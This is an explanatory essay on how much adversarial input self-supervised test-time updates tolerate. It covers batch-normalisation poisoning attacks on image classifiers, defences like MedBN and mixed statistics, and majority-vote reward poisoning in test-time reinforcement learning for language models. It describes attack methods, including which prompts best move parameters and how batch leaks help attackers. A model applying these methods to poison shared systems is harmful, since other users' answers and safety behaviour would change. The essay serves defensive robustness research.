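# How much adversarial contamination self-supervised test-time updates can tolerate

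## Models that learn from their inputs, and how statistics measures bad data

Most machine-learning models stop changing once they are deployed, but some keep updating while they serve requests. A test-time update is a change to a deployed model's parameters (the internal numbers set by training) or statistics, which the system computes from the unlabelled inputs it is serving, meaning inputs that come without correct answers. Developers want these updates because conditions after deployment rarely match the training data. When a camera lens gets dirty or a hospital buys a new scanner, a frozen model loses accuracy. But updating from inputs gives anyone who can send one some influence over the model that everyone else uses. The question is how large the hostile share of the inputs can grow before other people's answers change. Researchers in robust statistics, the branch of statistics that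 deals with partly bad data, have worked on a version of that question since the 1960s.

Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, describe an image-recognition service that many customers share. Requests arrive in batches. Suppose 20 of the 200 images in one batch come from an attacker. The service updates its parameters on the whole batch before returning predictions for it, so the attacker's 20 images can change the predictions for the other 180. The attacker cannot see or modify anyone else's images and does not know the update rule or its settings. However, the attacker has a copy of the original model, for instance because the service started from a public release, and can use it to prepare the hostile images in advance.

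A hostile input is one that an attacker chose in order to influence the update, and every other input is benign. The contamination fraction, ε, is the hostile share of the batch, here 10%. Nguyen and Nguyen also distinguish victim inputs, whose answers the attacker wants to change. These count as benign because the attack targets them rather than using them to influence the update. The labels apply to inputs rather than accounts, since one account could send both hostile and benign inputs.

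### Three kinds of test-time update

Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, write the general form of a test-time update as φ⁺ = Update(φ; D, F). Here φ is whatever part of the system may change, D is the set of test inputs, and F is outside feedback, such as a user's correction. The system then uses φ⁺ to serve inputs in the same deployment. The working memory that a language model builds up while it writes an answer does not count, because it is part of ordinary inference. In the self-supervised case F is empty, so the update relies only on the inputs and the model's own outputs.

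The mildest kind of update re-estimates normalisation statistics. Many image networks contain layers that take each internal signal z, subtract a mean m and divide by a standard deviation s, so that later layers receive values on a familiar scale. A frozen model takes m and s from its training data. AdaBN, an early method that Niu and colleagues cover, replaces them with the mean and standard deviation of the test inputs, and a later method, α-BN, mixes the old and new values in a fixed ratio. Neither method uses labels or changes the learned weights. But when m and s come from a batch, each image's normalised signal, (z − m)/s, depends on every other image in that batch.

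Another kind makes the model more confident in what it already predicts. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log p, summed over the possible answers. A classifier that gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has an entropy of about 0.80, which falls to about 0.39 if the probabilities become 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Tent, the standard method, adjusts the model to lower the entropy on the current batch. *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs* (2026) notes that Tent changes only the normalisation statistics and a few scale-and-shift parameters. A related method, pseudo-labelling, treats the model's most probable answer as true and trains on it, with the loss −log p for that answer. Neither method checks whether the most probable answer is correct. *SLM-TTA* (2025) gives both losses, averaged over the inputs in the batch, for a model that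 generates text from speech token by token. For language models, some researchers prefer to minimise perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts each next token of the text.

The most far-reaching of these methods is reinforcement learning on rewards that the model produces itself. In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a language model samples many answers to one prompt, called rollouts, with 64 in the main set-up. A script extracts the final answer from each rollout and treats the most common one as correct. Rollouts that match it earn a reward of 1, the others earn 0, and a gradient step makes the rewarded rollouts more likely. This majority-vote reward can reinforce a wrong answer. For example, if 40 rollouts end in "12" and 24 end in "15", the 40 earn the reward even when 15 is right. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) addresses this weakness for models that read images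 by adding to the vote the score of a separate judge model trained on labelled data.

Live training on users' reactions is closely related to this method. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, a maker of coding tools, ships a retrained version of its Composer model as often as every five hours. The reward comes from what users do with the model's code, so F is not empty. An attacker would have to fake reactions as well as send inputs, which is a different problem.

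Niu and colleagues distinguish how much evidence goes into one update (a single input, a batch, or a longer history) from how long the update lasts. After updating on one prompt, for example, a system may reset or keep the change permanently. Resetting limits how long a hostile input can affect the system, but it doesn't protect benign inputs in the same batch.

The three kinds of update rely on two simple operations, the mean and the median. Normalisation statistics and batch losses are means. The majority-vote reward starts with a vote, and a vote between two answers is a median, because if we code the answers as 0 and 1, the median of the codes is the majority's choice. So the mean and the median, the two oldest examples in robust statistics, are useful guides to these systems despite their simplicity.

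### Two models of the attacker

Any guarantee about ε depends on an assumption about how the hostile inputs got in. The classic one is Huber's ε-contamination model, from 1964. Every input is drawn independently from the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ, where P is the benign distribution and Q can be any distribution. The attacker may choose Q with full knowledge of P and the algorithm, but does not see the other inputs in the sample, and can only add points, not remove or change benign ones.

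In Huber's model, ε is the probability that an input is hostile, so only the expected number of hostile inputs is fixed, as *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out. The actual share varies from batch to batch, especially when batches are small. With 200 inputs and ε = 10%, the expected number is 20, and about 95% of batches contain 12 to 28. With 16 inputs, roughly one batch in fifteen is at least a quarter hostile. A method that tolerates 20% of each batch can therefore still fail occasionally against an attacker who sends 10% on average.

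Strong contamination is harsher. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, defines it in two steps: n inputs are drawn from P, then the attacker inspects them and replaces any εn of them with arbitrary points. The hostile share now has a hard cap, but the attacker can adapt to the sample and remove benign inputs that would hinder the attack.

Huber's model suits an attacker who can only send inputs, but not perfectly. It requires the hostile points to be independent of each other, and a real attacker would coordinate them. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) describes an intermediate category, oblivious contamination, in which the attacker may plan all the corruptions together but must commit to them before seeing the sample. The attacker in the shared image service, who tunes 20 images jointly on a private copy of the model, fits this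 category.

Strong contamination fits an attacker who sees the batch, for instance through a leak or by working inside the service. Even then it is somewhat pessimistic, because it assumes the attacker can also remove other people's inputs, which someone who sees them may not be able to do. An attacker who sees the benign inputs and can only add to them is a closer match. A defence that withstands strong contamination also withstands this weaker attacker.

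*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves that an attacker who sees the batch before corrupting it (adaptive) has essentially the same power as one who does not (oblivious), including when they can only add points, provided that the defender can collect a larger sample and run the algorithm on a random part of it. For the problem of deciding between two known distributions, *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) finds that the two types of attacker require comparable amounts of data after a slight rescaling of ε. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, however, reports sharp separations between them for robust mean testing. In practice, the defender may not be able to collect the larger sample, since a service that must answer 200 requests now cannot wait for 2,000. It therefore seems safer to treat a leak of the batch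 as a real gain for the attacker.

Another mismatch between theory and deployment is that both models assume benign inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution P. Test-time updates are used because P has moved away from the training data, often to where no labels are available, and P may keep moving. The update is supposed to follow P and ignore Q, but no one can tell from a single odd-looking input which of the two produced it.

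### Breakdown point and worst-case bias

The best-known measure of robustness is the breakdown point. Hampel introduced it in 1971, and Donoho and Huber gave the finite-sample version in 1983, according to Werner (2024) in *Robust Statistics meets elicitability*. For an estimate computed from n values, the breakdown point is the smallest fraction m/n such that an attacker who replaces m of the values can push the estimate arbitrarily far.

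An attacker can move the mean as far as they like by replacing a single value (m = 1) with a huge number. Its breakdown point is therefore 1/n, which goes to zero as the sample grows. The median of 200 values stays within the range of the benign ones until the attacker controls 100 of them, so its breakdown point is 50%. This is the maximum possible in large samples (Ghosh and Jana, 2026, *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences*). Intuitively, once hostile values make up half the sample, no rule can tell which half is benign.

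Below the breakdown point, contamination can still shift the estimate, but only by a limited amount. Worst-case bias is the largest shift that a given ε can cause. For the median, it has a simple formula if the benign values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and the sample is large. The attacker causes the largest shift by putting every hostile value far out on one side, say the right. Half of all the values then lie to the left of the median t, and all of those are benign, so (1 − ε)Φ(t) = 1/2, where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution below t. The shift is 0.14 standard deviations at ε = 10%, 0.57 at 30%, and 1.34 at 45%. Moving the hostile values even farther out does not increase it. The mean, however, shifts by εR when the hostile values are at distance R, so its shift has no limit unless R does.

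Finite samples add sampling noise. Kamath gives the median's error as at most a constant times 1/√n + ε, where the first term is the noise and the second is the error from contamination. In a batch of 200, the two terms are equal when ε is about 7%, or 14 hostile inputs. With fewer hostile inputs, the attacker's effect on any one batch is smaller than the noise. A constant push in one direction can still matter over many batches, because the noise tends to cancel and the push does not.

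A breakdown point of 50% means only that contamination below that level cannot push an estimate off to infinity. The estimate can still move at 30% contamination, and in many dimensions it can move very far. Taking the median of each coordinate separately, for example, gives a high breakdown point, but Chen, Gao and Ren (2017) prove in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* that the worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of coordinates. At ε = 10%, each coordinate can move by 0.14. Over 10,000 coordinates that adds up to a distance of 14, even though the contamination is far below the breakdown point.

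Pixel values and probabilities are bounded, and a classifier can only choose among its classes, so the definition of breakdown as an estimate going to infinity needs adjusting. For an estimate with a limited range, statisticians usually speak of breakdown when an attacker can drive it to the edge of that range, for instance a correlation to 1 or −1. A vote or a classifier's choice of class is either right or wrong, so the natural counterpart is the smallest share of hostile inputs that can force a wrong answer.

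### The smallest share that moves an estimate by δ

Chen and colleagues define a quantity that suits this situation better, the δ-breakdown point. It is the smallest ε at which an attacker can make the estimate computed from all inputs differ by more than δ from the estimate computed from the benign inputs alone, with a probability above some small constant. They let δ be finite partly because losses can be bounded. The δ-breakdown point is the inverse of worst-case bias, which gives the shift for a fixed ε. Of the available notions, it comes closest to measuring how much contamination it takes to change behaviour.

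The figures are for normally distributed benign values and a large sample, and they follow from the formulas above. Shifts and distances are in standard deviations of the benign values.

| Shift δ | Median | Mean, hostile values at most 3 away | Mean, hostile values at most 10 away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.4% | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.25 | 16.5% | 8.3% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 27.7% | 16.7% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 40.6% | 33.3% | 10.0% |

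If the largest acceptable shift, δ, is 0.1, the median tolerates 7.4% contamination, far below its breakdown point of 50%. The mean has a breakdown point of zero, but it tolerates a few per cent if the attacker's values are limited in size. If that limit is one standard deviation, the mean tolerates 10% at δ = 0.1, more than the median. Which estimate is more robust therefore depends on δ and on what the attacker can send, and the breakdown point reflects neither. Some shift is provably unavoidable with any estimate whenever ε is above zero.

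The comparison between the benign inputs alone and the whole sample also gives the baseline for measuring damage, which is the model that the same updates would have produced without the hostile inputs. The frozen original is the wrong baseline because a model that adapts to a new camera will behave differently from it even without an attacker, and that change isn't damage. An experimenter can run the updates with and without the hostile inputs, but an operator sees only the model updated on the whole sample.

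### What counts as a shift in behaviour

The δ in these definitions measures an estimate, such as a mean or a set of parameters. People who use the model care about its answers, and the link between the two is loose. A parameter change that leaves 999 predictions as they were may flip the thousandth because it lay close to a boundary. So δ has to refer to some chosen behaviour, and there are at least three candidates:

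- Accuracy on benign inputs falls. This is the goal of what the literature calls an untargeted attack, and δ is then a number of percentage points.
- The model gives one particular wrong answer that the attacker wanted. The target may be a whole class (every stop sign becomes a "go" sign) or, as in the attack of Nguyen and Nguyen, only inputs that carry a trigger, such as a sticker on an object. Average accuracy may hardly move, and for a single input δ is simply yes or no.
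- The model complies with more harmful requests. For a language model this can happen while its score on mathematics stays the same or rises, so a test of accuracy would miss it. Here δ is the rise in the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that it carries out.

An ε that is harmless by one of these measures can be large enough to cause harm by another. What the operator observes may not match any of them either, because a service without labels cannot measure its accuracy. The obvious substitute is to track how often the model predicts each class, but Nguyen and Nguyen design their attack to keep those frequencies close to normal.

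### A share of what

The choice of denominator can also change a contamination fraction by a factor of fifty. Suppose the 20 hostile images in the earlier batch of 200 all came from one account, and the other 180 came from 180 different customers. Suppose also that the attacker appears in only one of every fifty batches.

- Of the batch, ε is 10%. This is the figure that matters for normalisation statistics and for any single gradient step.
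- Of the stream, meaning everything the model receives over the fifty batches, ε is 0.2%. It matters when updates persist, though it hides how concentrated the attack was.
- Of the users in that batch, ε is 1 in 181, or about 0.6%. A limit on hostile users protects little unless the service also limits how much each of them can send.
- Of the prompts, ε is the share of a language model's training prompts that an attacker wrote.
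- Of the votes, ε is the share of rollouts on one prompt whose answers the attacker controls.

The share of prompts that are hostile can differ greatly from the share of hostile votes on a given prompt, because the attacker writes the prompt but the model generates the votes. If 1% of the prompts are hostile, the attacker may control none of the 64 rollouts on any benign prompt and nearly all of the 64 on a hostile one. A theorem that assumes only a minority of votes are hostile then doesn't apply to that hostile prompt, however rare such prompts are. In some cases, the number of hostile inputs matters more than their share of any total.

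## Batch statistics: how a few inputs change the predictions for all the others

Re-estimating normalisation statistics gives an attacker the most direct way to change the predictions for other people's inputs, even though it seems the safest kind of test-time update because it leaves the learned weights alone. The hostile inputs take effect while the batch is still passing through the network, before any gradient step.

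### One channel, 200 images

An image network turns each image into many grids of numbers, called channels. Each channel records how strongly one feature, such as an edge in a certain direction, appears at each position. The individual numbers are the activations. A batch normalisation layer handles one channel at a time. It pools the channel's activations from all positions in all images of the batch to compute the m and s in the formula (z − m)/s. (A learned scale and shift follow, which the arithmetic here leaves out.)

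If a hostile image raises the batch mean m, the normalised activations of all the other images fall. The next layer computes its own statistics from these altered values, so the disturbance can grow as it passes through the network. A benign image whose top two classes had similar scores may therefore get a different prediction. Every image contributes the same number of values to each channel, so an attacker who controls 5% of the images supplies 5% of those values.

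Suppose a channel has 200 activations, one per image for simplicity, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then 10 of them, picked at random, are replaced with the value 20. The ten new values add 200 to the sum, so the mean rises from 0 to about 1. The average square becomes (190 × 1 + 10 × 400)/200 = 20.95. Subtracting the squared mean leaves a variance of 19.95, so the standard deviation rises from 1 to about 4.5.

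Before the attack, normalisation left a benign activation of 0.5 unchanged. With the attacker's ten values in the batch, it becomes (0.5 − 1)/4.5, or −0.11. Many networks then set negative values to zero, so the feature is lost for that image. If the benign activations follow a normal distribution, the attack reduces the share that are positive after normalisation from half to 16%. The earlier formula, (1 − ε)Φ(t) = 1/2 with ε = 5%, shows that the median of the same 200 values moves by at most about 0.066, whatever ten values the attacker chooses.

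A real attacker controls pixels rather than activations, and because pixels have a limited range, the attacker needs to know which way to change them. Suppose a benign image has the normalised value u in some channel and a hostile image has v. As the hostile activation increases, u changes at a rate of −(1 + uv)/(ns), where n is the number of values in the channel and s is their standard deviation. The 1 comes from the change in the mean and the uv from the change in the standard deviation, so a hostile value has more effect the farther it already is from the mean. With a copy of the network, the attacker can trace this effect back through all the layers to the pixels and adjust them step by step.

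### The Distribution Invading Attack

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) built this attack in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* and named it the Distribution Invading Attack. They assume a powerful attacker, possibly an insider, who knows the model's current parameters and can read, but not change, every benign image in the batch. Later work, which belongs with the discussion of filters, assumes a weaker attacker.

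The experiments used batches of 200 images from three standard test sets, CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C. These contain photographs in 10, 100 and 1,000 classes, with added noise, blur, fog and similar damage. For each batch, the researchers picked one benign image at random as the target and chose a wrong label for it. They then adjusted the hostile images over 500 gradient steps to make the model give the target that label. The attack success rate is the share of batches in which the model gave the target the chosen label.

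The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among six update methods: Tent, four forms of pseudo-labelling, and one that only re-estimates the batch statistics.

| Hostile share of the batch | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | – | – | 58–81% |
| 5% | 23–26% | 26–47% | 93–99% |
| 10% | 46–55% | 72–94% | 100% |
| 20% | 83–93% | about 100% | – |

Five of the six methods also take a gradient step, but the attack succeeded by manipulating the batch statistics without accounting for that step. When the researchers included it in the attacker's calculations, the computation took about ten times as long and the success rate usually changed by less than a percentage point.

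The same approach can also lower accuracy for everyone. With 10% hostile inputs, the error rate on benign ImageNet-C images rose from 48% to 79% for the method that only re-estimates statistics, and from 45% to 75% for Tent. Adaptation had added more than 12 points of accuracy on this test set and the attack removed about 30, so a frozen model would probably have been more accurate for those users.

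An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed can avoid most of this loss. On CIFAR-10-C with 20% hostile images, Wu and colleagues added the accuracy of the other benign images to the attacker's objective. The attack still succeeded in more than 75% of batches, and accuracy fell by only about 2 points. The attack can also work when the changes to the hostile images are almost invisible. With each pixel changed by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, 32 hostile images per batch (16%) still gave nearly 100% success on ImageNet-C.

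The smallest share of adversarial inputs that can force a wrong answer differs from image to image, because some images lie closer to a class boundary than others. The table therefore doesn't show that ImageNet-C models have a single breakdown point of 5%. A success rate of 25% at ε = 5% means that a quarter of the targets had a threshold of 5% or less. This particular attack failed on the other three quarters, but a better one might have succeeded. The attack also had to produce one chosen wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label.

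Success rates also depend on how many steps the attacker runs. In *MedBN*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) reran the attack on CIFAR-10-C with 100 steps instead of 500. At 10% contamination, the success rate was 42%, compared with 55% in the original experiment, even though their images were more heavily damaged and so normally easier to attack.

The ranking of networks by robustness can change with ε. At 5% on CIFAR-10-C, the attack succeeded in 42% of batches against VGG-19, an older network, and in 16% against a Wide ResNet. At 20%, it succeeded in 79% of batches against VGG-19 and 94% against the Wide ResNet. So a test at a single contamination fraction can't establish which network is more robust.

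### Replacing the mean with the median

Median batch normalisation (MedBN) is the obvious fix. In each channel, it takes the median η of all activations in the batch, computes the spread ρ as the square root of the average of (z − η)², and normalises each activation z to (z − η)/ρ. The network needs no retraining, and Tent and similar methods can run on top of it.

Park and colleagues prove the familiar result that the median's shift, unlike the mean's, stays bounded until half of the values are adversarial. The bound is the range of the benign values, which can be wide. The much smaller figure of 0.066 holds only if those values are roughly normal. Shifts also combine across channels, so in a layer with 2,000 channels, a shift of 0.066 in each amounts to a Euclidean distance of about 3.

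A more serious gap is that the theorem covers only the centre. MedBN still computes the spread from the mean of the squared deviations, which a single adversarial value can inflate without limit. The spread therefore has a breakdown point of 1/n, compared with 50% for the centre. In the worked example, ρ is about 4.6, slightly more than the 4.5 under ordinary batch normalisation.

In experiments it did much better than that would suggest. The table shows success rates for the targeted attack on CIFAR-10-C, with batches of 200 and no gradient step.

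| Hostile share of the batch | Ordinary batch normalisation | MedBN |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22% | 7% |
| 10% | 42% | 10% |
| 20% | 84% | 19% |
| 30% | 97% | 27% |
| 40% | 99% | 38% |

On ImageNet-C with 10% hostile inputs, MedBN cut the targeted attack's success rate from 98% to 0.4%. Under the attack on overall accuracy, its error rate was 69.7%, compared with 69.6% without an attack. The same attack raised the error rate of ordinary batch normalisation from 66.6% to 81.5%. MedBN did less well on CIFAR-10-C, where 20% hostile inputs raised its error rate from 15% to 22%. Small batches are harder to protect. With about a fifth of the inputs hostile, the targeted attack succeeded 19% of the time in batches of 200 and 29% in batches of 16.

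When there was no attack, the defense lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10-C, 0.7 on CIFAR-100-C and 2.9 on ImageNet-C. This loss applies to every batch, including the great majority that may contain no hostile input.

MedBN may work so well despite leaving the spread unprotected because an inflated spread does less harm than a shifted centre. Inflating the spread shrinks the benign activations but keeps their signs and order, so fewer features disappear. Park and colleagues also found that, in the deeper layers, the attack moved both the centre and the spread less under MedBN. The theorem doesn't predict the smaller change in the spread, but it would make sense if protecting the centre in one layer leaves less disturbance for the next layer to amplify.

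They also tested a version with a robust measure of spread, the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of |z − η| and also has a breakdown point of 50%. The success rate of targeted attacks on CIFAR-10-C fell further, from 19% to 3%. But without an attack, the error rate rose from 15% to 18% on CIFAR-10-C, and on ImageNet-C it rose from 67% with ordinary batch normalisation to 85%.

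Some of that loss may be avoidable. For normally distributed values, the MAD is about two thirds of the standard deviation, so statisticians usually multiply it by 1.48. The paper's formula omits this factor, so the later layers receive values about 50% larger than they should. But activations are often far from normal, in which case no single factor would fix every channel.

### Mixing in the training-time statistics

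Another defence relies on statistics from the training data, which an attacker cannot change. Wu and colleagues compute the mean as τ·m_train + (1 − τ)·m_batch, and mix the variances in the same way, so the layer uses only training statistics at τ = 1 and only test-batch statistics at τ = 0. (One sentence in the paper reverses these two cases, but the appendix confirms the formula.) α-BN uses the same kind of mixture, but to improve accuracy rather than security.

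Mixing in the training statistics with weight τ multiplies the attacker's shift of the mean by 1 − τ. At τ = 0.6, the shift of 1 in the worked example becomes 0.4. The variance becomes 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 19.95 = 8.58, so the standard deviation is 2.9 instead of 4.5. The next table applies each method to the same ten hostile values. It assumes normal benign activations, training statistics of 0 and 1, and a MAD scaled by 1.48.

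| Statistics | Centre | Spread | An activation of 0.5 becomes | Benign activations above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean batch | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Mean and standard deviation | 1.00 | 4.5 | −0.11 | 16% |
| Mixed, τ = 0.6 | 0.40 | 2.9 | 0.03 | 34% |
| MedBN | 0.07 | 4.6 | 0.10 | 47% |
| Median and MAD | 0.07 | 1.1 | 0.41 | 47% |

The mixed mean still has a breakdown point of 1/n, since 40% of an unlimited shift is unlimited. But if hostile values have a limited range, the attacker needs 2.5 times as many for the same effect. With hostile values at most 3 standard deviations away and an acceptable shift of 0.1, the tolerable ε rises from 3.3% to 8.3% of the batch, slightly above the median's 7.4%.

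Mixing also reduces adaptation to real shifts by the same factor. If a new camera has moved the true mean by 0.5, the mixed estimate at τ = 0.6 is off by 0.3 even without an attacker. An attacker would need to control about 19% of the batch to cause the same error in a median.

Wu and colleagues found that accuracy was highest near τ = 0.5, where it was slightly better than with the test batch alone, and dropped sharply beyond about 0.7. With training-time statistics only, the benefit of adaptation disappeared. The best τ presumably depends on how far the test data have shifted from the training data, and an operator without labels cannot find it directly.

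They also noticed that the attack barely changed the statistics in most of the 53 normalisation layers of their ImageNet network but changed them strongly in the last few. So they used training-time statistics alone in the last layers and the mixture elsewhere. With 10% hostile inputs on ImageNet-C, this lowered the targeted success rate by about 50 percentage points with little loss of accuracy. With 20% hostile inputs, it lowered the rate by only about 20 points.

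Networks trained on deliberately perturbed images resisted the attack better. With 8 malicious images in 200, the attack's success rate on ImageNet-C was about 80 points lower than for an ordinary network, but with 32 it still succeeded more than 70% of the time. This defense requires access to training or a suitable public model.

Park and colleagues compared the mixture with a running average that starts from the training-time statistics and gives each new batch a weight of 0.2. On CIFAR-10-C with 20% hostile inputs, the targeted attack succeeded 34% of the time against the mixture and 18% against the running average. Adding MedBN lowered both success rates to about 9%.

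The low weight helps against an isolated hostile batch. But if an attacker shifts the statistics in the same direction in every batch, the running average reaches 89% of the full shift after ten batches. A fixed mixture never passes on more than a fraction 1 − τ of the shift.

### Newer tests, and networks without batch normalisation

The MedBN results depend on the attacker finding good hostile images, and the median makes that difficult. A small change in an activation has no effect on the median unless that activation is the middle one, so gradients give the attacker little guidance even where effective hostile images exist. Park and colleagues adapted an attack to their defence by keeping the median of the hostile values close to that of the benign ones. With Tent, it succeeded 7% of the time, against 18% for the original attack. But this extra condition restricts the attacker without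 directing more effort at the spread, which the theorem does not cover.

In 2026, Nguyen and Nguyen attacked a service running MedBN by computing gradients on a private copy of the model that uses ordinary batch normalisation, where gradients are informative. On CIFAR-10-C the attack still succeeded 72–84% of the time, compared with 79–96% without MedBN.

Half of each batch was hostile in this test, which is exactly the median's breakdown point, where no theorem offers protection. The result therefore doesn't settle how MedBN performs at lower hostile shares. The attack also weakens at lower shares. Against ordinary batch normalisation, it succeeded about 60% of the time when the hostile share varied evenly between 10% and 50%, and about 38% when most batches were near 10%. Neither paper reports how often these transferred images succeed against MedBN at 5% or 10%, the result an operator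 would most want to see.

The same experiments show that a defence against one attack can become much less effective when the attack changes slightly. Averaging the model's weights over time, a method related to keeping a running average of statistics, cut the attack's success rate to about 13%. The attackers then raised it to 41% by applying ordinary blurring, cropping and flipping to their images, without optimising against the defence.

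MedBN combined with a running average is the choice with the best published support for a batch-normalised network. In tests where 10–20% of each batch was hostile, targeted attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time. The tests covered only one family of attacks, with a modest number of optimisation steps, and no proof covers the estimate of each batch's spread.

Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, call adaptation on adversarial streams comparatively underexplored. Their defence, SAFER, makes several randomly blurred or otherwise altered copies of each image, discards the copy whose prediction agrees least with the rest, and updates the model using a weighted average of the remaining predictions. They report better resistance to attack on three image datasets.

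SAFER scores agreement using features standardised by the batch mean and standard deviation, then averages the scores over the batch. Hostile images can therefore influence which version of a benign image SAFER discards. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends poisoning attacks to federated systems, in which separate clients adapt a model to their own data.

All the success rates above come from networks with batch normalisation. Transformers, the networks behind large language models, usually normalise each input with statistics from that input alone, so a hostile input cannot change the m and s of another. Methods that adapt to each input separately also avoid the problem, although Wu and colleagues note that they are usually less accurate than methods that use a whole batch.

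Without shared statistics, the attacker has to influence predictions through the parameter update, so the attack must simulate the gradient step that it could otherwise skip. The experiments with and without that simulation don't show how much contamination such a network tolerates, because both let the attacker use the easier route through the statistics. That tolerance depends on the training signal and on how the system combines the resulting gradients.

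## Self-made rewards: what a majority vote protects and what it does not

In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the method of Zuo and colleagues, a majority vote protects the label of a single prompt against a few bad votes. It seems a sturdier training signal than a batch mean because no single vote can move it far. But it offers much less protection against malicious prompts, which attackers can write even though they can rarely cast votes.

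### From a prompt to a parameter update

For each prompt, TTRL samples 64 rollouts and uses their most common answer as the pseudo-label. Each rollout gets a reward r of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise. To save computation, TTRL then trains on only 32 of the 64 rollouts.

The update uses an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. It converts the rewards into advantages:

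A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

A gradient step then makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, in proportion to A_i. The advantage applies to every word of the rollout, including the reasoning, although only the final answer counts in the vote.

If a share p of the rollouts match the pseudo-label, the mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Each matching rollout therefore gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), and each other rollout gets −√(p/(1 − p)). In the earlier example, where 40 of 64 rollouts ended in "12", the advantages are 0.77 and −1.29. If all the rollouts agree, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on the parameters.

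This normalisation gives the most weight to the least trustworthy rewards. Each rollout that matches the winning answer gets an advantage of 2.24 when that answer has a sixth of the votes, but only 0.33 when it has nine tenths. Yu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, point out that GRPO suits training with known answers, where a rare success is informative, whereas in TTRL a rare reward only means that the rollouts disagreed. When they replaced the normalised advantages with fixed values, a small maths model's accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.6% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 73% to 75% on the larger MATH-500. They also found that answers of middling frequency were the main source of wrong rewards, so their full method leaves out the rollouts that gave them.

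The same arithmetic suggests that the most useful prompts to an attacker are those on which the rollouts split almost evenly, with slightly more of them giving the attacker's answer. The total upward push on the winning answer is proportional to p × √((1 − p)/p) = √(p(1 − p)), which is largest at an even split. Such a prompt should therefore move the parameters more than one on which the model is already certain.

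Without an attacker, TTRL raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter maths model on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%. But the gains depend on what the model already knows. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found large improvements only where the model suited the task before training.

### How many bad votes flip a label

Suppose the leading answer has a share a of the n votes and the runner-up has a share b. The vote margin is Δ = a − b, so the runner-up is Δn votes behind. An attacker who can add votes needs Δn of them to force a tie. These added votes make up Δn/(n + Δn) = Δ/(1 + Δ) of the new total.

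An attacker who can replace votes needs fewer than one who can only add them, because switching a vote from the leader to the runner-up closes the gap by two. The required share is Δ/2. With Δ = 0.2, the thresholds are 17% for added votes and 10% for replaced ones. Both reach 50% only when the vote is unanimous (Δ = 1).

In the example with 40 votes for "12" and 24 for "15", Δ is 0.25. Adding 16 votes for "15" (20% of the new total) or switching eight votes from "12" to "15" (12.5%) produces a tie, and one more makes "15" win. The replacement formula assumes an attacker who sees the votes and chooses which to change, as in strong contamination. If the attacker's votes replace others at random, as in Huber's model, the threshold is again Δ/(1 + Δ).

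The breakdown point of a majority vote therefore varies from prompt to prompt, and on hard problems it can be low. On AIME 2024, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's most frequent answer accounted for only 16.6% of its answers. On a prompt with that split, an attacker who supplied 14% of the votes could make any answer win, even one that no rollout had produced.

A flipped label does limited damage, at least to the average reward. In the AIME 2024 run, only 37% of the initial pseudo-labels were right, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. A wrong rollout should receive a reward of 0, and it usually does even when the label is also wrong, because the two wrong answers usually differ. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit".

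But reward accuracy is a poor measure of safety. Suppose 10 of 64 rollouts share a wrong answer, 4 are right, and the other 50 are scattered across other wrong answers. If the shared answer wins the vote, 50 of the 64 rewards (78%) are correct, but every positive reward goes to a wrong answer.

Training on wrong labels doesn't always reduce accuracy on other prompts. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) picked 32 maths problems on which a small model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 training steps, none of the pseudo-labels was right, yet accuracy on two other sets of maths problems had improved. Nobody had chosen these errors to cause harm, and the experiment measured only mathematics. Still, it shows that the share of wrong labels alone is a poor guide to the effect on other prompts.

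### More rollouts remove sampling error but not bias

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works out when collecting more votes makes the majority more reliable. It considers a prompt with two possible answers and m independent rollouts, each correct with probability ρ. The population majority, which is the answer that would win with infinitely many rollouts, is correct if ρ is above one half and wrong if ρ is below it.

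Let B be 1 if the population majority is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let V be the probability that the sampled vote disagrees with the population majority. The probability of a wrong pseudo-label is then exactly

U = (1 − B)V + B(1 − V).

The sampling error V shrinks quickly as m grows. If γ is the distance between ρ and one half, V is at most exp(−2mγ²). With 64 rollouts and γ = 0.1, where 60% of rollouts are expected to be right, the bound is 28%. With γ = 0.2, it is 0.6%. The true values of V are lower, roughly 5% and less than 0.1%.

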